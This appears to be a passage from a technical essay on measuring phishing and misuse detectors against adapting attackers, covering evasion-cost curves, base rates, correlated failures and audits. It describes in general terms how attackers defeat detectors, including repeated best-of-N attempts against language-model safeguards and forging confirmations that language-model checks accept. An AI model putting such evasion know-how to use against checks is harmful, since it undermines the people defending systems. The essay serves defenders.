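The minimal evasion cost that Allagan and colleagues calculated for phishing websites leads directly to a curve. Their survival rate S(B) is the share of detected phishing sites whose minimal evasion cost is greater than B, so these sites stay detected when the attacker can spend B. If D(0) is the detection rate before any evasion, then

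D(B) = D(0) × S(B).

| Attacker's budget B | S(B) with all 30 features | S(B) with eight features and the hardest changes ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% to 28% | 42% |
| 4 | 2% to 3% | 19% |

A detector that starts at 95% with all the features would catch 21% to 27% of the sites at a budget of 2 and almost none at 4. The median cost among sites that can evade detection is 2 in both columns, so it does not show how they differ at higher budgets.

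The three features that attackers changed most were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its form sends the visitor's data. The form's destination is closely tied to the attack's goal because the form collects the password, but Allagan and colleagues class it as easy to change. When they treated the certificate as harder to obtain, the median cost rose from 2 to 3 with the eight features but stayed at 2 with all 30, because other easy changes remained.

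Limiting the attacker to 50 test queries per site didn't help much either, raising the survival rate at a budget of 2 by at most 8 percentage points. All these figures come from an old dataset and assigned costs, so a defender should reuse the method but not rely on the figures.

When attackers generate many versions of one attack, the natural measure of their budget is the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a chosen share of targets, such as 90%. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of attacks. The first has an independent 5% chance of missing each new version, so an attacker who tries 45 versions has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The second always misses the same 5% of attacks and catches every version of the rest, so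 trying more versions doesn't help the attacker.

If testers make n independent attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses this rule to turn a failed search into a minimum cost in dollars. The minimum applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

### When most alarms are false

A curve of detection rates still doesn't show how rare attacks are. Suppose a company receives one million messages, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

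| | Before attackers adapt | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 40% |
| Attacks caught | 95 | 40 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 60 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 3.8% |

If π is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

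A detector that catches 95% of attacks could flag only about one harmless message in 10,500 if half its alarms were to be real. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the main limit on an intrusion detector's performance. The same arithmetic applies to misuse classifiers, whose false refusals can outnumber the attacks they stop.

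*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on real web pages while varying how common phishing was, with each detector's threshold set to catch 90% of phishing pages. For the best of its four models, 97.5% of alarms were real when phishing made up 24% of the pages, 54.3% when it made up 1%, and 8.9% when it made up 0.05%. These figures imply that the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless pages each time, so its errors on them hadn't become more frequent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, used without training on the task, the share of real alarms fell from 93.5% to 3.9%.

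The share of attacks in the training data matters too. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, tested two word-based classifiers on six public email collections. Classifiers trained on data with many attacks kept high recall at a fixed threshold, but their recall fell sharply under an alert budget (a cap on the number of alarms). In the example above, a team that can investigate only 200 alarms would have to raise the threshold enough to remove about 900 of the original 1,095, including some raised by real attacks.

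By contrast, classifiers trained on data with few attacks missed many more attacks when attacks became common, though their alarms were mostly right. A defender should therefore choose the threshold based on the expected share of attacks and the number of alarms staff can handle, and recheck it when either changes. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan did not test intent-level features, but a detector using them would face the same limit on alarms.

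### Retraining and keeping old rules

Retraining on recent examples should help when attackers have only reworded the request for a password. If they now ask for it over the phone, the defender needs a new feature or a check outside the email.

Retraining in response to losses makes more sense than retraining on fixed dates. Suppose one missed attack in 50 succeeds and costs the company $20,000. The 55 extra misses in the table then cost about $22,000 per million messages, which would pay for a lot of labelling. Invariant training can make retraining less frequent. TIF, for example, cut the number of updates from 65 to 38. After each update, the defender should also test the detector on older attacks, because attackers can return to an old method once the retrained detector no longer detects it.

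Pattern rules are still worth keeping where they take little compute and raise few false alarms. For example, a rule that matches the hash of a known malicious file takes almost no compute and hardly ever flags a harmless file. Many attackers also don't try to hide. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages from npm, a public repository of JavaScript software, and found no evasion technique in 80.3% of them. The share among all malicious packages may be lower, because the best-hidden ones are the least likely to be in a collection of known malware.

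Rules that look for known attack patterns should only be able to raise an alarm. If the absence of a pattern also counts as evidence that a message is safe, an attacker can lower the message's risk score by rewording it. A rule based on the word "urgent" isn't precise enough anyway, because so many honest emails contain that word.

### Testing whether detectors fail together

A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the existing one misses. Suppose two detectors each catch 800 of 1,000 attacks.

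| Result | If their misses are independent | If they share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the attack | 640 | 760 |
| Only one catches it | 320 | 80 |
| Both miss it | 40 | 160 |

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) discusses several ways to measure this overlap. The simplest is the double-fault rate, the share of attacks that both detectors miss, which is 4% in the independent case and 16% in the other. Another is the Q-statistic. If both detectors catch a attacks, both miss d, and each catches b and c that the other misses, then

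Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is 0 for the independent detectors and 0.97 for those with the shared weakness.

Different models often have similar weaknesses. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) combined 15 malware classifiers, and the combination was only modestly better than its best member. Classifiers that used the same type of feature were largely redundant, and even those that used different types agreed most of the time. Combining SecureNet and PhishingV3, two of the phishing detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, offers more potential benefit. Phrases expressing urgency were 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the phishing that only SecureNet caught than in the phishing that both caught. SecureNet therefore catches some of the less urgent phishing that PhishingV3 misses, although both struggled when the usual login phrases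 were missing.

Joint failures are harder to measure when the attacker adapts. If testers optimise one message against the first detector and another against the second, they can't count joint failures, because the detectors never received the same message. They should instead attack the combined system with a single message and record how much effort it takes to get past it.

The result also depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Biggio and colleagues simulated a login system that scored a user's face and fingerprint and merged the two scores. When set to accept 90% of genuine users, it accepted 0.1% of impostors. That rose to 10% for impostors with a perfect copy of the victim's face and about 70% for those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint, because one very convincing score outweighed the other.

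Raising an alarm whenever either detector flags a message would prevent that, but it combines the false alarms of both. Two detectors with a false positive rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 2,000 of every million harmless messages. For a fair comparison, the combined system and the single detector should therefore have the same overall false positive rate.

### Checks the attacker cannot write

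Some decisions shouldn't depend on a detector's reading of the message at all. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, studied tools that attack computer systems to test them, then check whether the attack worked. They could fool nine of the 15 checks in one such tool, and all nine relied on content that an attacker could write. The other six used a secret generated by the tester, a signal over a separate channel, or a direct look at what the server had stored.

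Replacing a fixed rule with a language model made forgery harder but didn't prevent it. The rule failed once the attacker controlled about 2% of the server's response, and the language models failed at a median of 50%. When cases were routed between a rule and a model, attackers could forge 99% of the confirmations. Their success rate fell from 97% to 0% when the decisive evidence was moved to a channel they couldn't write to. That protection fails if the server under test is the adversary.

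The same reasoning applies to payments, though the setting differs from phishing. If an email that seems to come from a supplier asks a company to pay into a new bank account, an employee can phone the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, not one from the email. That call goes to the same number however convincing a language model has made the email.

Such a call is worth making if

p × L × s > c,

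where p is the chance that a request is fraudulent after passing the detector, L is the loss if it is, s is the chance that the call exposes the fraud, and c is the cost of the call. For a payment of $50,000, a 90% chance of exposing a fraud and a $10 call, p has to exceed about one in 4,500. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the detector catches 95% of them, about one in 20,000 of the requests that pass is fraudulent, and the call isn't worth making. At a detection rate of 40%, it is about one in 1,700, and the company should call every time.

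The company should use the lower rate here, because a $50,000 payment justifies a lot of effort by the attacker. Cheaper attacks are another reason to use it. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, so attackers can now justify larger budgets than before.

### Signs that attackers are getting through

A missed attack produces no alarm, so the number of alarms is a poor warning that detection has fallen. In the worked example, detection fell from 95% to 40%, but total alarms fell only 5%, from about 1,095 to 1,040, which many companies would attribute to a quiet week.

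Victim reports are more informative. They come from people who entered a password and regretted it, suppliers who never received a payment, and customers who received strange email from an employee's account. The defender should look up the detector's score for each reported message and check what the missed ones have in common. Reports arrive late and many victims never notice, so a low number of reports doesn't prove safety.

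Random audits don't depend on victims, but they have to be large because attacks are rare. After attackers adapt, about one in 16,600 of the messages that pass the detector is an attack, so an audit of 1,000 random messages has only a 6% chance of including one. If the audit finds none, the rule of three still allows for up to 3,000 missed attacks per million messages, far more than the company receives. Even lowering that upper limit to 100 per million would require auditing about 30,000 messages and finding no attacks.

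Auditors can do better by focusing on messages where a miss is more likely or would do more harm, such as payment requests, first-time senders and scores just below the threshold. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested a related idea on claims that several language models agreed on. When reviewers checked the 10% of claims that a detector ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. On some unfamiliar datasets the ranking was worse than chance, so part of every audit should stay random.

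A rise in pages that the detector can't read may mean that attackers are hiding from it. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports that automated scanners couldn't retrieve the phishing content from 77% of 6,020 confirmed phishing addresses, because of access errors or because the site showed scanners something else. A series of nearly identical messages whose scores fall step by step may also mean that an attacker is probing the filter to get past it.

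Defenders can also send their own harmless imitations of new attacks through the live system. A batch of 100 would make a fall in detection from 95% to 40% obvious the same day. These tests cover only the evasions the defender has thought of, so the next batch should imitate each newly reported miss.
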